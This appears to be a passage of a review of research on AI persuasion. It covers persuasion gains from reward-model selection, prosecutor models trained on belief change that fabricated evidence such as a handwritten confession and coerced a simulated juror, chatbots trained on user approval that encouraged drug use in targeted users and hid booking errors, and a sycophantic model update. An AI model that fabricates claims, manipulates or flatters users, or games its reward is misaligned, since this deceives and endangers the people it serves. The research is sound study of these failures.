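In the later experiments, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies to each message from a participant. For each draft, the reward model used the conversation so far to predict how much the participant's opinion would have changed by the end. The system sent the draft with the highest predicted change, but this selection didn't train the chatbot itself.

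This method is less short-sighted than ToMAP's, which rewarded each message for its immediate effect. A question that changes nobody's mind can still score well if conversations containing such questions tended to end in large shifts. But the system does not plan, as GDP-Zero does with its tree search. To look one exchange further ahead, it would have to simulate the listener's possible answers, find the best response to each, and average the results:

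value of a = average over answers u of [highest V(h, a, u, a′) over next replies a′]

Suppose the chatbot is talking to the woman who opposes closing Mill Street to cars. The reward model predicts a final shift of 9 points if the chatbot cites shop takings in the neighbouring town, and 7 points if it asks what worries her most. The question scores lower because chatbots in the training data often followed such questions with weak arguments. The system therefore cites the takings. A planner would consider her possible answers to the question and the chatbot's best reply to each. Say she is equally likely to mention deliveries, where the best argument would shift her opinion by 14 points, or parking, where it would shift it by 6. Asking the question would then produce an average shift of 10 points, so the planner chooses it.

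Another weakness is that the reward model learned from correlations. A message congratulating someone on changing their mind will appear mostly in conversations where persuasion succeeded, but it did not cause the change. The reward model could have learned to favour such replies, so the researchers tested its choices in new randomised experiments.

### Gains from the reward model

The table gives each model's persuasive effect, in percentage points, with and without the reward model. Meta's Llama models are open, meaning that anyone can download and retrain them.

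| Model | Without reward model | With reward model |
|---|---|---|
| *Second experiment (12 drafts)* | | |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 8.97 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 9.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.38 | 8.09 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.55 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.44 | 11.50 |
| *Third experiment (20 drafts)* | | |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 | 8.89 |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | 9.66 |
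| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | 11.78 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 | 12.74 |

The reward model added 2.32 points on average to the open models, a clear gain on a base of 7.3. It made no difference to the companies' own models in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average gain for these models was 0.63 points, which is statistically significant but small.

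Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models may write more uniform drafts, leaving the reward model less to choose from. If the drafts' effects follow a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will be 1.63 standard deviations better than the average draft, and the best of 20 will be 1.87. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore raises the gain from picking the best one by only about 15%, while halving the differences between drafts would halve that gain.

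With the reward model, the smaller Llama became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers warn that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. They may be right, but the experiment does not quite show it, because the small model wrote the drafts and a fine-tuned GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, chose between them. The study did not test a small reward model.

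The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate the conversations that seemed most persuasive. They used a statistical model to predict each participant's final rating from their starting view, the issue and personal details, then selected the quarter of conversations in which the actual rating exceeded the prediction by the most. Fine-tuning on 9,270 of these conversations added only 0.26 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. One likely reason is that an unusually large shift often comes from an open-minded listener or from chance, so the chatbot's messages may contain nothing worth copying. The reward model learned from both successful and unsuccessful conversations, which gave it a chance to learn how they differed.

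Ordinary training by a developer made a bigger difference than either method. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. They estimate that using ten times as much computing power for a model's initial training adds only 1.59 points. OpenAI has not published enough detail about what it changed between the two versions to explain the gain.

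### Information about the user

Many people fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the chatbot personal information in about half of the conversations, chosen at random. In the first experiment, this information was the participant's starting rating and their written explanation of it. In later experiments, the researchers also trained Llama models and the reward model to use nine further details, including age, education, political party and trust in AI.

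Across all these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. The benefit is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), but no single method added as much as one point.

A chatbot without the personal information could still read and respond to everything the participant wrote during the conversation, and many participants probably repeated the reasons they had just given in their written explanation. The experiment therefore shows that giving a chatbot personal information in advance adds little, but it doesn't measure how much a chatbot gains by adapting during the conversation.

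### Conversations and single messages

Some participants read a persuasive message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's conversations moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than its messages did, and GPT-4.5's moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. However, Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that customised messages and in-depth conversations with chatbots worked no better than a single basic argument.

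A seven-turn conversation has room for more arguments than a 200-word message, so even a clear advantage for conversation would not show that responding to the user caused it.

The advantage of conversations over messages also seems to have been short-lived. Among people who answered again a month later, the effect of GPT-4o's conversations had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17, while the effect of its messages had fallen from 6.05 to 3.00. In a second round of conversations, on a wider range of issues, the effect fell from 8.99 points to 3.75, so 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained across the two rounds. The best estimate is that a month later, talking to the AI and reading a few paragraphs from it had almost the same effect. But the later estimate for messages is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so conversations may have kept some of their lead.

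### Eight ways to persuade

In most of the persuasive conversations, the chatbot received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven each described a strategy. The table compares those seven with the basic prompt, in percentage points. It also gives the average number of fact-checkable claims the chatbot made per conversation in the third experiment.

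| Prompt | What the chatbot should do | Gain over basic, all experiments | Gain over basic, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Combine any of the strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up varied arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
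| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the user's own values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then argue | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |

The information prompt worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the chatbot no strategy.

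Deep canvassing comes closest to testing the conversational path, because its instructions set an order. The chatbot was told to ask open questions, reflect the answers back and acknowledge the user's feelings before offering any evidence. In the third experiment, these conversations averaged nearly eight chatbot messages, about one more than with the information prompt, but only 2.4 claims. The chatbot seems to have listened a lot while arguing very little. The poor result could mean that listening first is a bad order for a chatbot, or just that the chatbot presented too little of its case.

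The strategies may also work better when people use them than when chatbots do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that users may not believe an AI has empathy, and that their results do not show how well the strategies work in general. The chatbots did appear to follow their instructions. GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations on every strategy, and the strategy in the prompt scored highest on average each time, though no human graders checked this.

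### Information density

A conversation's information density is the number of fact-checkable claims it contains, true or not. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated strongly with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more people. The average correlation was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. That slope is fairly precise, but the correlation's 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight prompts to compare.

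The researchers also estimated that information density explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all their experimental conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models. The calculation uses R², the share of the variation in final ratings that a statistical model accounts for. In effect, it is

share explained = (R² with claims − R² baseline) / (R² upper bound − R² baseline)

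The baseline model uses each participant's starting rating and which experiment they were in. The second model adds the number of claims expected from their combination of chatbot, prompt and training. The upper-bound model also adds the change of opinion expected from that combination. The 44% therefore refers to differences between conditions, not to how much the number of claims in a conversation explains about whether a particular person changes their mind.

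Because prompts were assigned at random, we can conclude that the information prompt caused both more claims and more persuasion. But the extra claims may not explain all of the persuasion, because the prompt also told the chatbot to cite studies, use analogies, correct misconceptions and build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Any of these could make a chatbot sound more expert, which is a matter of tone. Attributing the whole effect to the number of claims assumes that the prompts changed nothing else that affects persuasion.

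The results for the norms prompt show that this assumption is too strong. In the third experiment, the prompt produced 7.6 more claims than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have added about 2.3 points, but it was slightly less persuasive. A statistic about how many people support a policy counts as a claim, just as a statistic about the policy's effects does, but it may give the listener less reason to change their mind.

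A comparison between models supports the same conclusion. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 made 22 claims and shifted them by 15.5.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked their result with a different measure, asking participants whether they felt they had learned a lot. The pattern was similar, so the result does not depend on how GPT-4o counts claims. But people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something. Limiting how much the AI can say is a more direct test, and the later contest with expert humans did this by slowing the AI down.

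### What did the reward model learn?

If the reward model had only learned to pick the draft with the most facts, the extra claims should account for all of its gains. With the Llama models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the 2.32 points it gained. Another of the researchers' analyses gives a higher estimate of 0.49 points per claim for the second experiment, but even that accounts for only about a quarter of the gain. With the companies' models in the third experiment, 0.32 extra claims would account for 0.1 of the 0.80 points gained.

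This calculation is rough, because the value of a claim probably varies with the model and the issue. Still, it suggests that the reward model learned to do more than favour replies that said more. It may have favoured claims that were more relevant to what the participant had just written, or that were explained more clearly. Participants who talked to a Llama model with the reward model rated how much they learned 3.28 points higher on a 100-point scale.

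There is less sign that it learned to use the course of the conversation. Conversations were slightly shorter when the reward model was used. The smaller Llama averaged 5.9 messages with it and 6.4 without it, and the larger one averaged 6.1 and 6.4. So the gain did not come from keeping people talking. A slow build-up of questions before the main argument also seems unlikely, though a short conversation can still be well ordered.

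The reward model may still work through tone. The published comparisons of conversations with and without it cover claims, accuracy, perceived learning and opinions, but not warmth, confidence or the use of questions. Comparing the chosen drafts with the rejected ones would show what the reward model favoured, because each set of 12 or 20 drafts answers the same message under the same instructions. An experiment could then give people replies that differ in tone but make the same claims.

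The researchers think a reward model could achieve more than theirs did. All the drafts for a reply came from the same prompt, so if the chatbot was instructed to tell stories, the reward model could only choose between stories. Letting it choose between strategies at each turn would give it a wider range of drafts and would better test whether it can learn when to listen and when to argue.

### The most persuasive combination

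Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone used every available method at once. They trained a statistical model to predict the persuasive effect of each combination of chatbot, prompt, personalisation and training, then measured how far opinions had moved in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. Each prediction came from a model trained without that conversation, which guards against selecting conversations that had gone well by luck.

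The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1 points.

Most of the 15.9 points seems to come from choosing a good model and telling it to use information. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 15.5 and 15.4 points with the information prompt, although only about half of those conversations used the reward model to choose replies and only about half used personal information. The 15.9 figure is for the best combinations of models and methods the researchers had tried by May 2025, so it isn't a limit on what AI can do.

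However, *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI's summary of the study, notes that the strongest effects came from sustained discussions full of information, and that it is unclear whether people would choose to have these outside a paid survey.

### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. It rated 81% of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. On the sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the human fact-checkers.

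The methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures in the third experiment were 72% and 82%. The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August version, but its accuracy rate was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% overall.

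The reward model itself lowered the Llama models' accuracy rate by only 2.2 points and made no clear difference to the accuracy of the companies' models. Imitation raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 points, probably because most of the conversations they copied came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than they were. It did not make them noticeably more persuasive.

None of this shows that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. To test whether they are, the researchers told the larger Llama to use made-up information. It was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference was not significant (−0.73 points). The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, though, so the test could easily have missed an advantage for falsehood. Comparing all the conditions gives somewhat better evidence. For a given total number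 of claims, conditions with more inaccurate ones were never significantly more persuasive, and in some of the data they were less persuasive.

AISI suggests that errors increase because a model making more and more claims runs out of facts it reliably knows and starts to use weaker material. That would fit the information prompt, but it is harder to apply to the reward model, which added only about one claim per conversation. The reward model's scores did not depend on accuracy, so a false claim lowered a draft's score only if it also made the draft less persuasive.

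## What training for belief change does to honesty

In the political experiments, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. But the reward model in those experiments only chose between drafts, so they could not show what a chatbot learns when it is rewarded during training for changing minds. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* by training small language models to act as prosecutors. The models were rewarded almost entirely for convincing a simulated juror that the defendant was guilty.

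### A trial with a fixed list of evidence

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published proceedings run from 1674 to 1913. Cheng, Shen and colleagues had already turned these trials into a game in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026). They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to break each transcript into separate items of evidence. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutors on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on another 100.

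Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. There was no defence lawyer. The prosecutor saw the whole list of evidence, while the juror saw only a summary of the charge and whatever the prosecutor chose to say. The prosecutor's instructions were to be honest about what it presented. It sent three messages, and after each one the juror gave its reasons and a probability that the defendant was guilty.

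The fixed list makes it possible to count fabrications. An auditor (the same model that played the juror) only has to compare the prosecutor's messages with the list, whereas in an open debate someone would have to research every claim. Mentioning a specific person, object, document, date or number that appears neither on the list nor in the summary of the charge counts as a fabrication, but a far-fetched inference does not. Distorting a listed item counts separately, as misrepresentation. An example is saying that a witness identified the defendant inside a shop when the witness only saw a man of similar build near it.

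Strictly, this measures faithfulness to the list. A listed witness may have lied in court, and Gemini may have left out a detail that was in the transcript.

The auditor also looked for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. Four of these distort the facts: false information (which here means fabrication), misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are coercive:

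- belief coercion, or telling the juror what to conclude or what probability to hold
- procedural manipulation, such as misstating the burden of proof
- impersonating an authority
- threats
- group pressure
- discouragement
- making the listener dependent on the persuader

The 31 permitted strategies include evidence and logic, but also time pressure, appeals to guilt and fear, and subtle cues that work unconsciously. A conversation with no misaligned strategies could therefore still be manipulative.

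Doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them (kappa 0.81). They saw the verdicts before judging, which probably raised agreement. None of the 30 games came from the models trained on belief change alone, which fabricated the most.

### The reward

The formula is

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score encourages the model to lay out its answer correctly. Suppose the juror starts at 0.10, and honest arguments raise its belief in guilt to 0.60. With a format score of 1, the reward is 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. If an invented confession raises the belief to 0.95 instead, the reward is 0.95. Training would therefore favour the invented confession.

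The prosecutor's reward depends on the juror's final belief, so the prosecutor, unlike ToMAP, can learn to use an early message to prepare for a later one. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that instead rewards the change in a simulated listener's beliefs at each turn, reading those beliefs from the model's internal outputs. That reward could still favour a lie if the listener believes it.

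### What the prosecutors learned

Wei and colleagues told one version of the juror to be stubborn and start with a 10% belief in guilt. Over 100 training steps, the average increase in this juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one, out of a possible 0.90. The average final belief was therefore 0.96, which means the juror's belief must have ended above 0.5 in more than nine-tenths of the trials. Real Old Bailey juries did acquit people, so these results probably reflect the prosecutors and the juror more than the strength of the cases.

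Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. By the end of training against the stubborn juror, the smaller model fabricated something in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games when it trained against a neutral juror who started at 50%. The models also put more pressure on the juror, with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief."

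One test case shows how the conversation shaped the fabrications. Two men, Ackerman and Gutteridge, were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor's first message raised the juror's belief in guilt to 0.45. The juror replied that the case still lacked an eyewitness to the theft or a confession. In its next message, the prosecutor cited two items that were not on the evidence list. One was a note in Gutteridge's handwriting that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." The other was surveillance video from a pub, which could not have existed because the trials in the collection took place no later than 1913.

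The prosecutor answered the juror's objection, which is the kind of adaptation a persuader is supposed to learn from the course of a conversation, but it used evidence it had made up. This is only one example, and the study does not measure how often fabrications answered an objection.

The habit carried over to two tasks that the models had not trained on, both from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using facts such as whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. After the courtroom training, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated more than twice as many claims in these tasks. The nutrition evidence is weaker because all 28 games use the same five facts.

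These results also cast some doubt on an earlier success. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models as prosecutors in the same game, and all three persuaded a simulated juror better than GPT-5-mini did. In some tests, one of them moved the juror from 50% to virtual certainty of guilt every time. Cheng and colleagues suggested that training on varied jurors had taught the models to stress causal links and anticipate counterarguments. That may be right, but someone should check how often the models made things up before crediting the gains to better argument.

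Other studies disagree about how general the problem is. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. Wei and colleagues cite similar findings for models trained on user feedback. However, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in deception when it rewarded a model for outcomes. The model already deceived in 51% of cases before training, and the small amount of training may partly explain the null result.

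### Honest arguments also worked

The prosecutors may have turned to fabrication because nothing else persuaded the juror. To test this, Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games, some with instructions to use a single strategy, and calculated how strongly each of the 42 strategies correlated with the juror's final belief. They adjusted for differences between cases, models and types of instruction, since some cases are easier to win whatever the prosecutor says.

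Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly correlated with larger shifts in belief. But logical appeals were also linked with larger shifts, as was anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgements). The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest success, so training could reinforce whichever successful strategy the model found most easily. Fabrication may be easier to find because the evidence on the list limits how strong a logical case can be.

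These correlations don't show what caused the shifts, and neither do the ones behind the reward model in the political experiments. For instance, a prosecutor may start demanding a conviction only once the juror is nearly convinced.

### Lying or failing to notice

A model that fabricates a claim might know that it is unsupported, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or might fail to notice, which they call hallucination. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims from before, midway through and after training, and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true.

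The researchers questioned the model in two ways. In the first, they asked it directly, outside the trial, and showed it the case and the evidence. In the second, they replayed the trial up to the message before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with a question that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the record.

Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, but models got worse at recognising any given set of fabrications as their training went on. Models also made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is not deliberate, because the model accepts the false claim.

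The direct questions support this conclusion better than the courtroom ones do, because a prosecutor who tells the judge that an invented claim is true may be confused or may be keeping up the lie. The published example also should not have been in the test. It comes from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man during a ghost scare, and the supposed fabrication is that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night. Under the auditor's instructions, claims about missing evidence should not count as fabrications.

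### Instructions and clean examples

The simplest remedy Wei and colleagues tried was a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They also tried fine-tuning the models, before reinforcement learning, on 614 conversations in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. Either the model itself or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote these conversations.

The table gives the effects of these measures, and of the penalties described below.

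| Remedy | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| *Misaligned strategies, before reinforcement learning* | | |
| Longer prompt | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Longer prompt and the model's own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Longer prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| *Misaligned strategies, after 200 steps with penalties* | | |
| Longer prompt | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Longer prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | −72.1% | −60.5% |
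| *Rise in the juror's belief, after 200 steps with penalties* | | |
| Longer prompt | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Longer prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The early improvements faded once the models were trained for belief change without penalties, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. Telling a model the rules had little effect when training rewarded breaking them. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then invented a letter from the alleged victim's secretary.

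### Penalties

The next remedy subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. In the earlier example, the invented confession would now receive a reward of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, still slightly more than the honest case's 0.60. If the prosecutor also told the juror what to believe, the reward would fall to 0.35. So a misaligned strategy increases the reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3, which few can do when the maximum rise is 0.9.

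Penalties more than halved the use of misaligned strategies. Most of the reduction was in coercion, while distortion was harder to remove. The penalty applies only once per strategy, so a prosecutor who has invented one witness can invent five more without further penalty. The same auditor imposed the penalties and measured the results, so models could have learned to evade it. The doctoral students' check offers some reassurance because it included models trained with penalties.

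The penalties and longer prompt also made the gain in persuasiveness much smaller. The belief shift grew by 26% to 27%, compared with 76% and 132% for the two models trained on belief change alone, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differed. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples gave the best balance of honesty and persuasiveness, similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini itself and the larger GPT-5.5. A model with 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

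In the case of the stolen clothes, the penalised prosecutor relied on the clothes found under a bed, the defendants' false denials and Gutteridge's locked room, and did not invent a note or video. After two messages, the juror's belief had reached 0.82. But neither message mentioned Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room herself. Leaving out inconvenient evidence is not one of the 11 misaligned strategies, and the game gives the prosecutor a reason to do it.

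Abdulhai and colleagues use a measure called "belief misalignment", which compares the listener's beliefs with the truth before and after a conversation and can detect some misleading uses of true statements. If a house has no garage and the buyer's belief that it has one rises from 50% to 90%, the seller has misled the buyer, whatever the seller's exact words. Across 60 conversations, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, higher than four alternatives. It only works where the truth is known, which rules out most criminal trials.

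Abdulhai and colleagues trained a model to keep belief misalignment low in the house task. It scored 0.11 on misalignment, compared with 0.49 for a standard model of the same size. Its task performance was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, though they describe this as no significant sacrifice. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations, without reinforcement learning, reduced misalignment to 0.25 with almost no loss on the task. That is encouraging, but in the courtroom game the benefit of clean examples faded once training began to reward belief change.

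### Teaching models to spot fabrications

If models fabricate because they lose track of the evidence, teaching them to recognise fabrications should help. Wei and colleagues added this as a second training task, with 1,924 examples. Half were true (items from the evidence list and paraphrases of them) and half were false (earlier fabrications and listed items with one detail changed). The altered and paraphrased items kept the model from relying on clues such as length and style.

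The models became almost perfect at detecting fabrications, but used about as many misaligned strategies as models without this training. Penalties reduced misaligned strategies without much improving detection. So failure to recognise fabrications can't be the main reason the models misbehave. A model that presents a claim it can identify as invented looks more like a deceiver by the researchers' definition, unless it doesn't check its claims as it writes.

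### From simulated jurors to people

The juror was unusually easy to deceive because it was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was "always true", although the prosecutor might leave some out. A real juror could doubt the handwritten note, ask to see it or hear the defence challenge it. Training in this game therefore rewards lies that nobody can expose, and it is unknown how much the models would fabricate against a listener who checks. The remedies performed similarly with a second juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but that was also a language model.

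Some kinds of fabrication may also persuade simulated listeners more than they persuade people. Chen and colleagues found that language models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, such as expertise and citing authorities. Replies that combined these with logic and emotion persuaded 57% of real posters and 66% of simulated ones. In another Old Bailey case, a trained prosecutor invented a forensic document examiner, a tactic that might work less well on people than on simulated listeners.

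Cheng and colleagues compared simulated verdicts with real ones from ten Old Bailey court sessions. The verdicts matched 55% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. It is hard to say whether even 80% is good without knowing how often the real juries convicted, since a juror who always convicted might do nearly as well. The simulated jurors were more likely to convict when the strongest evidence came first, even when instructed to follow the rules of probability, under which the order should not matter. A prosecutor could learn to exploit this, but the result doesn't show that the same order would sway people.

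Dalmiere and colleagues tested a series of training stages by having 835 US adults read short texts on ten political issues. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 that its developer had altered to refuse fewer requests, but it still refused to make texts more persuasive until they trained it on conspiracy websites. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors started fabricating without such preparation.

The conspiracy-trained model moved readers by an average of 0.10 on the study's agreement scale. Further training on persuasive arguments raised this to 0.18, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations. In the last stage, the researchers gave the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had shifted earlier readers' opinions more. This stage was the closest to rewarding the model for changing beliefs, and it added only 0.03 standard deviations.

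This result suggests that training on belief change may not always make a model more persuasive to people, so the large gains with simulated jurors may not carry over to real readers. But the last stage reused arguments from the stage before, so there may have been little left to learn. The readers also could not reply. Dalmiere and colleagues did not measure whether the texts were true, so their study cannot show whether the more persuasive models were less honest.

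## Influence learned from user approval

Unlike the courtroom prosecutors, most chatbots don't have the job of persuading anyone, but developers often train them partly on users' approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. If users approve of replies that flatter them or hide bad news, a chatbot can learn to influence them even if nobody asked it to.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

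Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how much influence a model could learn from user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model, and gave it several roles. As a therapist, it talked to people with problems such as gambling or drug use. As a booking assistant, it used a tool that always failed with an error the user could not see. It also answered political questions and advised people who were considering trying something harmful, such as smoking.

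A language model, usually another copy of Llama, took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10. No real users took part. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probability, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 gave 7.2. Williams and colleagues treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, collected new conversations with the updated chatbot, and repeated the process.

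Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The AI therapist encouraged people to gamble or take drugs. The booking assistant, which got low ratings when it mentioned the error, claimed the booking had gone through.

In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded such replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers then made most of the therapy chatbot's users prefer sound advice and a minority prefer encouragement of their harmful behaviour. The chatbot could see notes on each user, like those a memory feature stores, which described the minority as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

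In one example, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days asks whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the therapist's guidance, a chatbot trained with 10% of such users told him to take it, but it urged him to stay off the drug when the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

A rough calculation with invented ratings shows why such cues matter. Suppose the minority rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If p is the chance that a user belongs to the minority, encouragement earns more on average when

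9p + 2(1 − p) > 5p + 8(1 − p)

which means when p is above 0.6. With no information about the user, p is 0.02 and sound advice wins easily. But suppose that 90% of the minority and 1% of everyone else show some cue. Among users who show it, p is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.0098), or about 0.65, and encouragement now earns more.

A chatbot can learn whom to target from a cue that does not mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both types of user, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference in the notes. The chatbot learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible.

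In another test, both types of user began with identical information, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded during a two-turn conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behavior and in 20% of conversations with the other users. This is some evidence that a model can learn to use the course of a conversation to decide whom to manipulate. The result doesn't show that the chatbot asked questions to tell users apart, because their reactions to its first message may have been enough.

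### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect on the therapist, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.

Those tests were poor at detecting the problem. Scores for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) often barely changed after the harmful training. When only 2% of the therapist's users had rewarded encouragement, the scores were the same as before training. The test questions probably lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

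The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked reliably. The therapist chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. The booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but began discouraging people from booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. The filter's instructions stated that users could not see errors and that hiding one was deception, but it still missed much of this deception. Like the penalties for the courtroom prosecutors, a filter can discourage only the tactics its judge recognises.

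The main weakness of the study is that Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. Their results show that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful replies, but not how many real people would reward such replies. Most conversations also lasted only one or two turns. In trials of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase, so the study provides little evidence about manipulation that builds up slowly.

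### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the GPT-4o update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

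OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals, but a made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.63. If approval counts for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65, so training favours flattery even though only the weights have changed.

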